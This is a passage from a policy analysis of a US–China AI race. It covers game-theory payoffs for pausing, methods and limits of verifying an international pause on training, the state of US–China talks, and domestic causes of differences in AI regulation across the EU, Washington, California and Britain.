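If the rival pauses, racing is better when 76.5 − 0.15*L* is more than 47.5 − 0.05*L*, which means *L* is below 290. If the rival races, racing is better when 40 − 0.2*L* is more than 8.5 − 0.15*L*, which means *L* is below 630. The best choice therefore depends on the size of the loss:

- Below 290, racing is always better, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
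- Between 290 and 630, pausing is better only if the rival pauses too.
- Above 630, pausing is always better, even alone.

At every value of *L*, both countries do better if they pause together than if they race together. The argument against pausing alone therefore also supports an agreement. When *L* is below 290, the agreement needs a way to deter cheating. When *L* is between 290 and 630, each country would keep the agreement voluntarily as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

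An *L* of 290 is almost three times the value of the whole prize. A government might accept such a figure if it expected a catastrophe to kill much of its population, but probably not if it expected an expensive cyberattack.

### Which assumptions matter most

The thresholds depend heavily on how much a country gains by racing alone. If it gained 60 instead of 90, the thresholds would fall from 290 and 630 to 35 and 120. The argument for racing is therefore strongest if a short lead in AI brings lasting dominance, and much weaker if the country behind can soon buy or copy the same technology.

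They also depend on how much one country's pause reduces the risk, which the game assumes falls from 20% to 15%. On the strictest version of the argument, the risk would stay at 20%, and a country facing a racing rival would get 40 − 0.2*L* from racing and 8 − 0.2*L* from pausing. The expected loss is the same either way, so the country should race however large *L* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model from investment theory, in which the shared danger does not affect the decision and fear of being beaten drives the race.

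If one country's pause instead cut the risk to 10%, a country whose rival kept racing would do better to pause at values above 310. Between 310 and 670, each country would prefer to do the opposite of the other, and both might refuse to pause in the hope that the other would.

Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If all three probabilities were a tenth as large, the thresholds would rise to 3,890 and 7,830. A president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated, as Trump does, would race under almost any estimate of the loss. Evidence about the danger could therefore change a government's choice even if its rivalry with China stayed the same.

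### What published models add

The best-known model of an AI race is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

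The model includes "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory compared with its own. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. A bigger lead or a less hostile rival therefore lets the leader be more cautious without losing. The two-country game leaves out this possibility because its countries start out even.

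Later models change who bears the risk and what competitors know. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that cuts corners bears the risk, which gives it a stronger selfish reason to be careful than if the catastrophe were shared. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer papers. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

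People also race for reasons that a calculation of payoffs may miss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices added to a participant's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. They attribute unsafe development partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not just to a taste for risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but they may also fear falling behind.

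Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing mainly because it makes the rival more likely to race. The two-country game cannot represent this effect, because each country treats the other's choice as fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Both points are plausible, but a country that pauses gets these benefits only if its rival notices and responds.

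### How far China is behind

Most of the evidence suggests that American developers lead by months, not years. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. That estimate predates most of this year's progress and covers only publicly known models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The gap can disappear on narrow tasks, as it did when China's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

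The gap in computing power looks much wider. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them, or about 6%, to China, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). China's true share could be higher, because many of the counted chips have no known owner.

A country that leads by six or seven months may be able to pause for longer than that without losing its lead. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, through published research, stolen secrets or distillation, and has less to copy once the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, they imply that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's work,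 but Gan did not measure that share.

In the same model, if only the leading country pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the leader's own pause. This contradicts the claim that pausing alone makes nobody safer. But Gan assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger for everyone, for example by building a defence. If instead each country's development stays dangerous until it is finished, the risk is still 79% after both have paused for 24 months.

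Gan's results also point to a risk in Amodei's proposed waiting period. If the follower races, a rule that delays the leader's use of new models for research reduces the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the global danger, because the delay comes late in development, when the follower can catch up while both countries' models are highly capable.

The United States could probably pause AI development for a short time without falling behind, but not for several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that strong chip export controls and protection against theft of model weights might let the United States control frontier AI development through domestic law alone, at least for a time. A longer pause would need China's agreement, and each government would want to check that the other was complying.

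### What each method of checking detects and misses

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to confirm that owners were using known data centres only as declared and that nobody was hiding others, but no single method does both well.

**A chip inventory** would start with declared sites, where Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips are fairly easy to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to track: Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. An inventory also would not show what the chips are used for.

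**Satellites and electricity records** can find large sites that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100 equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

| H100 equivalents | Power | What an observer can see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
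| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Software reportedly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records also fail to single out small sites, since millions of businesses draw as much power as the smallest site in the table. A cryptocurrency mine can also resemble an AI data centre because it draws power steadily day and night. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show whether a site is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

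Ten megawatts is a high limit for this purpose. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in training, and real training runs might reach 40% of that. For 10,000 chips to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk would take:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A site barely large enough for satellites to find could therefore train such a model in a month. It would take about ten months to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

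Inspections can reveal undeclared chips in a building and changes to how the machines are connected. The connections matter because developers can train one model across several smaller sites. Inspectors could limit this by restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send text answers but not to coordinate training. However, somebody has to suspect a site before inspectors will visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Governments may also fear that foreign inspectors will steal model weights or military secrets.

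**Records of training runs** can show what the chips in a known data centre have been doing. The owner logs each job, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both countries trust to check that the results match. They then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, or 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If checked records cover 95% of them, 30,000 chip-days remain, enough for about 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the EU threshold, but the same gap every month would add up to the threshold in ten months. This method cannot be used to check data centres that nobody has declared.

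**Whistleblowers** can expose a secret project that has no visible data centre, or report false records at a declared one. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to informants' families. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but question how well they would work against a small, loyal team. As AI takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

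Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, including security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic, and intelligence work. The checks that rely on people could start soon, but a determined government could probably still evade the technical ones, because engineers have not yet built or tested many of them. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about an early agreement. They think physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology, though governments would have to grant that access.

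### Research that is too small to find

Even perfect control of large training runs would not stop AI progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a cap on computing power. To stop those gains, a pause would also have to restrict research, which leaves much less physical evidence than large training runs do.

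Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes restricting research, and its draft agreement would monitor groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. Satellites become unreliable at detecting groups of chips that are still more than 600 times that size.

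Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. If inspectors reviewed the training code on every large cluster, they could look for unfamiliar methods that might have come from secret research. This check would fail if the group doing the secret research also had a large hidden cluster.

Banning the research would deter many people even if inspectors could not find every laboratory. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. He guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut their combined effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative. AI systems that could do the research themselves would weaken this deterrent, because a secret project would then need chips but few willing experts.

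A ban would also have serious drawbacks. Scher's 28 possible checks include monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, and he warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. A pause limited to large training runs would be far less intrusive and easier to verify, though it would slow progress less.

### How good the checks have to be

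Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In the two-country game with *L* at 100, a country that keeps a joint pause gets 42.5. If it cheats, it gets 61.5 when nobody finds out, or 20 when its rival finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely discovery is above:

(61.5 − 42.5) ÷ (61.5 − 20) ≈ 46%

In Gan's model, a detection chance of only about 32% is enough to deter cheating, because he assumes different payoffs. But deterrence at that level is fragile, since a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would still escape detection about 68% of the time. A government may also break a pause openly, as happened with the nuclear test moratorium.

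Inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough for the other country to respond, and this becomes harder as a pause continues. Governments and companies keep installing chips, so a cheating country can train faster each year. In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to overtake a halted leader falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster to provide the same protection, which costs more.

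With Gan's figures, both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" describes a five-year joint pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the 19 months should not be taken as a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, because it follows from growth in computing power. Halting the production of chips for frontier training, as some researchers propose, would slow that growth and give inspectors more time.

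### Talks between governments

The international talks under way in early December 2026 concern incidents, testing and common standards, not a pause.

When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met again in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China said it would take place in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026).

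On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported a speech by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. He said the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI and were still setting up the channel for it. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries would have to agree on what counts as dangerous before a pause based on capability thresholds. Exchanging testing methods could help them do so, but it doesn't commit either country to stop anything.

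The channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. The two countries would also have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. McGuire thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September summit's limited results.

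Canada wants a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported in September that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had discussed the idea with his foreign counterparts. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December, days after an apparent cyberattack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the board had become more urgent but did not confirm that it would be created. If the new board, like the Financial Stability Board, could only make recommendations, it could propose common rules for testing and incident reports but could not order a company or country to stop training.

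The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement since the American midterms. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, says the EU hopes that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opening in the new Congress but says progress will take time. Congress can pass domestic rules that make an agreement easier to keep, but only the president can conclude a treaty, and 67 senators would have to approve it, while Democrats will have 56 seats.

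## Domestic causes of the differences between jurisdictions

The EU has a binding AI law and the United States has no federal equivalent. The usual explanations are domestic differences in legal tradition, political institutions, the location of the AI industry, organised interests and public opinion. Rivalry with China may explain why governments hesitate to pause AI development, but it does not explain this difference, because the EU and the United States both fear falling behind.

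### Legal tradition

The precautionary principle allows officials to restrict a product before scientists have established that it causes harm. The EU's treaties have made it a basis of environmental policy since 1993, and officials also apply it to food and chemicals. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have instead required agencies to weigh the costs of a major rule against its benefits, which is hard to do for a harm that has never happened. Americans also rely more than Europeans on lawsuits after an injury.

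In a summary of his book *The Politics of Precaution* for The Regulatory Review, the political scientist David Vogel writes that American procedures are meant to prevent regulators from restricting something harmless, while Europe's precautionary principle is meant to prevent them from permitting something harmful.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, draws a similar contrast for digital technology. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay based on her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, she calls the American model market-driven, the European model rights-driven and the Chinese model state-driven. She argues that Americans often doubt that governments understand technology well enough to regulate it, while Europeans worry more that technology companies do not understand democracy and fundamental rights. In a 2023 interview, geopolitique.eu's *The Battle for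 the Soul of the Digital Economy*, she said that the American model has never existed in a pure form.

The AI Act fits this explanation, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks even if nobody has been hurt. But Vogel's history shows that the contrast is recent. Until about 1990, American rules on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs were usually stricter than European ones. The EU then became stricter than the United States on GM crops, chemicals and hormones in beef. A deep legal tradition should not reverse within a few years, and Vogel gives equal attention to public pressure and politicians' preferences. Scholars Strategy Network points to 1995, when Republicans who opposed regulation took control of Congress, and Sweden, Finland and Austria, which all had strong environmental policies, joined the EU.

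*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested whether Europe is generally more cautious than the United States. The researchers compiled 2,878 distinct risks from published lists, drew 100 at random and compared the European and American rules on them for every year from 1970 to 2004. A risk scored +1 for a year in which European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. They also weighted the scores by how confident they were in them.

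The average over all risks and years was very close to zero, with no statistically significant difference. Europe did become slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, which is what would happen if three of the 100 risks moved from −1 to +1:

3 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.06

Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Later work by IRGC, a body that studies risk governance, similarly found overall parity with variation in both directions. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a book that also found both sides applying precaution selectively.

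Hammitt and colleagues compared the wording of rules, not how strictly officials enforced them. They also gave every risk equal weight and scored missing information as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. Any one risk had about a 3.5% chance of entering the sample, so the average is weak evidence about the famous disputes over GM food and hormones that Vogel relies on. AI has more in common with those cases than with a typical risk. The study is good evidence against the claim that Europe is more cautious in general, but Europe could still be more cautious about a few prominent new technologies.

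The American funding pauses for gain-of-function research are strong evidence against legal tradition as an explanation for the differences. Officials suspended that work before anyone had shown that a particular experiment would cause harm, which was in effect a precautionary measure. The EU also uses liability after the fact. Its revised product liability law covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, although the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

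### Political institutions

The Commission proposes nearly every EU law. The European Parliament must then approve the proposal, as must at least 15 of the 27 national governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and no president can veto the result.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, but Parliament and the member states' governments could add them to a bill they were already negotiating. Congress had no comparable bill under way when ChatGPT appeared, so its members had to write one and get it past committees, the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a possible veto.

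The single market also gave the Commission a reason to act. The treaties let the EU replace differing national laws with common rules, so the prospect of 27 national AI laws became an argument for a single European one. In the United States, concern about differing state laws is likewise an argument for federal preemption, which can mean deregulation rather than common rules.

The Act's legal basis in the single market probably also explains why most of its duties begin to apply when a company markets a model. The EU was regulating products that cross borders, and a model is not yet a product while it is being trained.

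Congress can still act when its members agree. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Veto points therefore matter most when the parties disagree. This explanation fits Britain less well, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, yet the guardrails Burnham proposed in November 2026 gave officials no power to shut a model down.

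### The Brussels effect

EU rules can change what companies do elsewhere, which Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article that introduced the term, argues that one jurisdiction can set global standards through markets alone if:

- it has a large domestic market;
- it has institutions capable of enforcing its rules;
- it is willing to adopt strict rules;
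- its rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than to capital;
- companies gain more from following one standard everywhere than from following several.

Market size is therefore not enough. In an interview with Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford calls becoming a regulatory power a conscious choice.

Frontier AI meets the last two conditions only in part. A developer usually trains a model once for all its customers, so it makes sense to keep one set of records, write one copyright policy and run one set of safety tests. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to spread those duties beyond Europe. But a developer can easily restrict access to a finished model by country, as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy, so a European withdrawal order would not have to affect users elsewhere. Training is also mobile, because a developer can use a data centre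 in Texas to train a model for customers in Paris. For these reasons, the Brussels effect is unlikely to spread a European pause to other countries.

Bradford also expects companies that have adapted to EU rules to lobby for similar rules at home, so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for federal regulation in 2026 fit that prediction, although the summer's hacking incidents explain them at least as well. Vogel adds that American states often copy European rules when Washington is deadlocked. Colorado used the AI Act's idea of high-risk systems in its 2024 law but has since weakened that law, so copied rules may not last.

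### Where the industry is based

Regulating an industry costs a country less when foreign companies bear most of the expense. The EU has few frontier developers, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* names France's Mistral as the strongest. Europeans would gain from safer models, while most of the compliance costs would fall on shareholders and employees in the United States.

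The best evidence comes from disagreements inside the EU. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow their own codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France, home to Mistral, and Germany, home to Aleph Alpha, had the most promising national model developers and were among the governments that wanted the lightest rules. They lost most of the argument a month later.

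The Omnibus also fits this explanation, because it delayed the rules that burden European banks, employers and manufacturers but not the rules for model providers, most of which are foreign. However, the late technical standards explain the same pattern, so the Omnibus cannot show which motive mattered more.

California is the clearest counterexample to this explanation. It hosts the leading developers and collects taxes from their employees, yet it regulates them more than the federal government does. Developers may find it hard to leave because so many researchers live there, and moving their headquarters would not exempt them from rules that apply to anyone doing business in the state. Their presence still seems to affect how strict the rules are. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that could have blocked a model's release, then signed one that mainly requires disclosure.

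The location of AI companies does not fully explain why Britain has not regulated AI as the EU has. Britain's best-known frontier developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so much of the cost of British rules would also fall on foreigners. A government may also regulate lightly an industry it hopes to attract, and Britain has courted American investment in AI.

### Organised interests

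A company that could lose billions from a rule has more reason to lobby than a citizen who would gain a little from it. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, so the share spent on AI rules is unknown.

Digital companies' declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which added up entries in the EU's transparency register. Meta declared the most, €10 million. Companies estimate their own spending for the register, so the European and American totals are not directly comparable. The European figures still show that the EU adopted its law despite heavy lobbying.

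European countries generally restrict political money more tightly than the United States does, and France bans company donations altogether. American law lets super PACs, groups that campaign independently of candidates, raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules over state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. American legislators who support strict AI rules therefore risk campaign spending against them, a threat that few European legislators face.

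Lobbying has sometimes coincided with weaker rules. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement under industry pressure. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, then in November proposed delaying the high-risk rules. It did not grant the delay the companies also wanted for model providers, so lobbying can explain at most part of the result.

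Many American voters think large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed with that view, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The poll measures distrust and does not show that companies get what they want.

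In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower progress and the US administration refused, which counts against a simple version of the explanation. Other powerful people in the industry agreed with the administration. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks played down the danger and opposed new rules. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, so its interests differ from those of a developer worried about its competitors. When the industry is divided, a government can side with the companies it already agrees with.

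### Public opinion and visible incidents

Elected politicians can be expected to regulate more where voters are more worried, and a visible accident would probably add to the pressure on them. Vogel thinks this helped make European regulation stricter than American regulation after 1990, when a series of regulatory failures made Europeans trust existing safeguards less.

Americans, however, are at least as worried about AI as Europeans. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a similar divide in another nine-country poll. Public worry alone therefore doesn't explain why the EU regulated AI before the United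 States and Britain.

Support for AI rules is also about equally high in the EU and the United States. In the EU's latest Digital Decade survey, 80% agreed that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*.

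Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered American voters. Eight in ten favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. But they disagreed about who should regulate AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. This may be one reason broad support for careful development has not produced a federal law.

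More recent American figures are similar:

- In a poll that Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.
- About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast.

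People also want AI regulated for reasons that have little to do with frontier safety. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) found majority support for an independent AI authority in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024, from about 60% in Italy to more than 80% in Britain. Support for strict workplace rules was sharply lower when respondents were told that AI creates jobs as well as eliminating them.

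Support for a pause is much lower than support for rules. The pollster Public First surveyed six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay. It interviewed more than 2,000 people in each, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, and continuing it because of its significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country preferred to continue. Only Britain passed 50%, and by less than the margin of error, so Digi24's description of a majority for a pause is too strong.

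The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results for the 2,064 Americans:

| | Pause | Continue | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Trump voters in 2024 | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Harris voters in 2024 | 58% | 28% | 13% |

The question did not specify how long the pause would last, who would enforce it or whether China would join, and those details probably matter. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, Dima reports, but nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not let others overtake it even if staying ahead meant taking risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey of 2,051 American adults from the same week, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and it would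 be hard to do both.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, dismisses the Politico results as a typical technology panic. He notes that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to fade with experience. Fear of everyday uses may fade this way, but using a chatbot teaches people little about whether a developer can contain its agents.

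Incidents seem to shape what people fear. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hacking had been in the news all summer. Newsom ordered his review after the same incidents, so they probably affected policy too. But they can explain the timing of government action better than the differences between jurisdictions, because governments in Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels all learnt of the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

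### Comparing four governments

| | EU | Washington | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Few, chiefly Mistral | Most Western developers | Headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company |
| What a new law needs | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | Both chambers, usually 60 senators, and the president | Both chambers and the governor | In practice, a government with a Commons majority |
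| Party control in 2026 | Shared among many parties | Republican until January 2027 | Democratic | Labour |
| Binding frontier law | AI Act | No general law | SB 53 | No general law |
| General pause on training | No | No | No | No |

California and the federal government share a legal culture and regulate many of the same companies. They differ in party control and in how easily opponents can block a bill. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of the California legislature, which has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule. Institutions and parties together therefore explain the difference in AI regulation better than legal tradition or industry location.

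Britain kept much of the EU's regulatory tradition when it left in 2020, its public strongly supports an AI authority, and its government could easily pass a law, so these factors do not explain why it has regulated AI less than the EU. Unlike the Commission, Britain does not have to keep 27 national markets open to one another. It also has less market power, because a developer would lose less revenue by refusing to serve Britain than by refusing to serve the whole EU. A British government that wants investment and early access to models has reason to prefer cooperation with developers.

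The EU's delay shows that the reasons a government passes a law can differ from the reasons it keeps to the law's timetable. The Commission's control over legislative proposals helped create the AI Act, and also let it propose the postponement after companies and governments complained. Public opinion apparently did not drive the delay. In December 2026, Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported continued distrust of Big Tech while the EU was considering looser AI rules.

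### What American trade pressure adds

The American government has also pressed other jurisdictions to regulate less. In April 2025 its mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice, according to press reports. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and limits on chip exports to them. In November Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

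The chip threat is especially relevant because Europe depends on American chips to build its own AI industry. But most of these demands concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act.

Trade pressure probably strengthened the case for the Omnibus without causing it. The Commission proposed the delay five days before Lutnick's offer, and European companies had been asking for one since July. The EU also published the Code of Practice despite the American objection and kept the duties that most affect American developers. If Washington's demands had decided the outcome, the EU would probably have removed those duties first.

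Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments have limited ability to restrain EU regulation with sanctions, and that the strongest limits would come from within the EU. The Omnibus supports her argument so far. A large fine or a withdrawal order against an American developer would be a harder test, because the Commission would have to weigh possible retaliation against European exporters.

Britain is more exposed to American pressure because it bargains alone. In December 2025 American officials suspended a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over its digital services tax and food standards. The suspension gave British ministers a reason to avoid a dispute over AI as well, although no public evidence shows that it decided their policy on shutdown powers.

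### Why the causes of regulation have not produced a pause

A developer needs staff and money for testing and documentation, while a pause delays its next product. A legislator can support testing and documentation rules and still fear the economic cost of a pause. The polls show that voters also distinguish between the two.

The EU and the United States also differ in how much of the AI industry they host. The EU can impose rules on American models with little loss to itself, but it has few frontier training runs to stop. The United States has most of the West's training runs and would bear most of the losses from halting them. The EU therefore faces the easier political choice but has less control over development.

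Veto points in Congress also do not fully explain why the United States has not paused AI development, because the executive branch can restrict some AI systems without a vote, as the Commerce Department did when it took Fable 5 offline. How far the president uses such powers depends largely on what he believes about the danger of AI and about China. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and he risks little with his own voters by refusing a pause because they are almost evenly divided on it. A president who believed the warnings could slow development without waiting for Congress, but a full halt would need new legal authority.

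European leaders who take the warnings more seriously have not adopted a pause either. Digi24 reports that von der Leyen joined the calls for one in September, but according to Dima, she offered talks with the leading developers on how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace of AI development.
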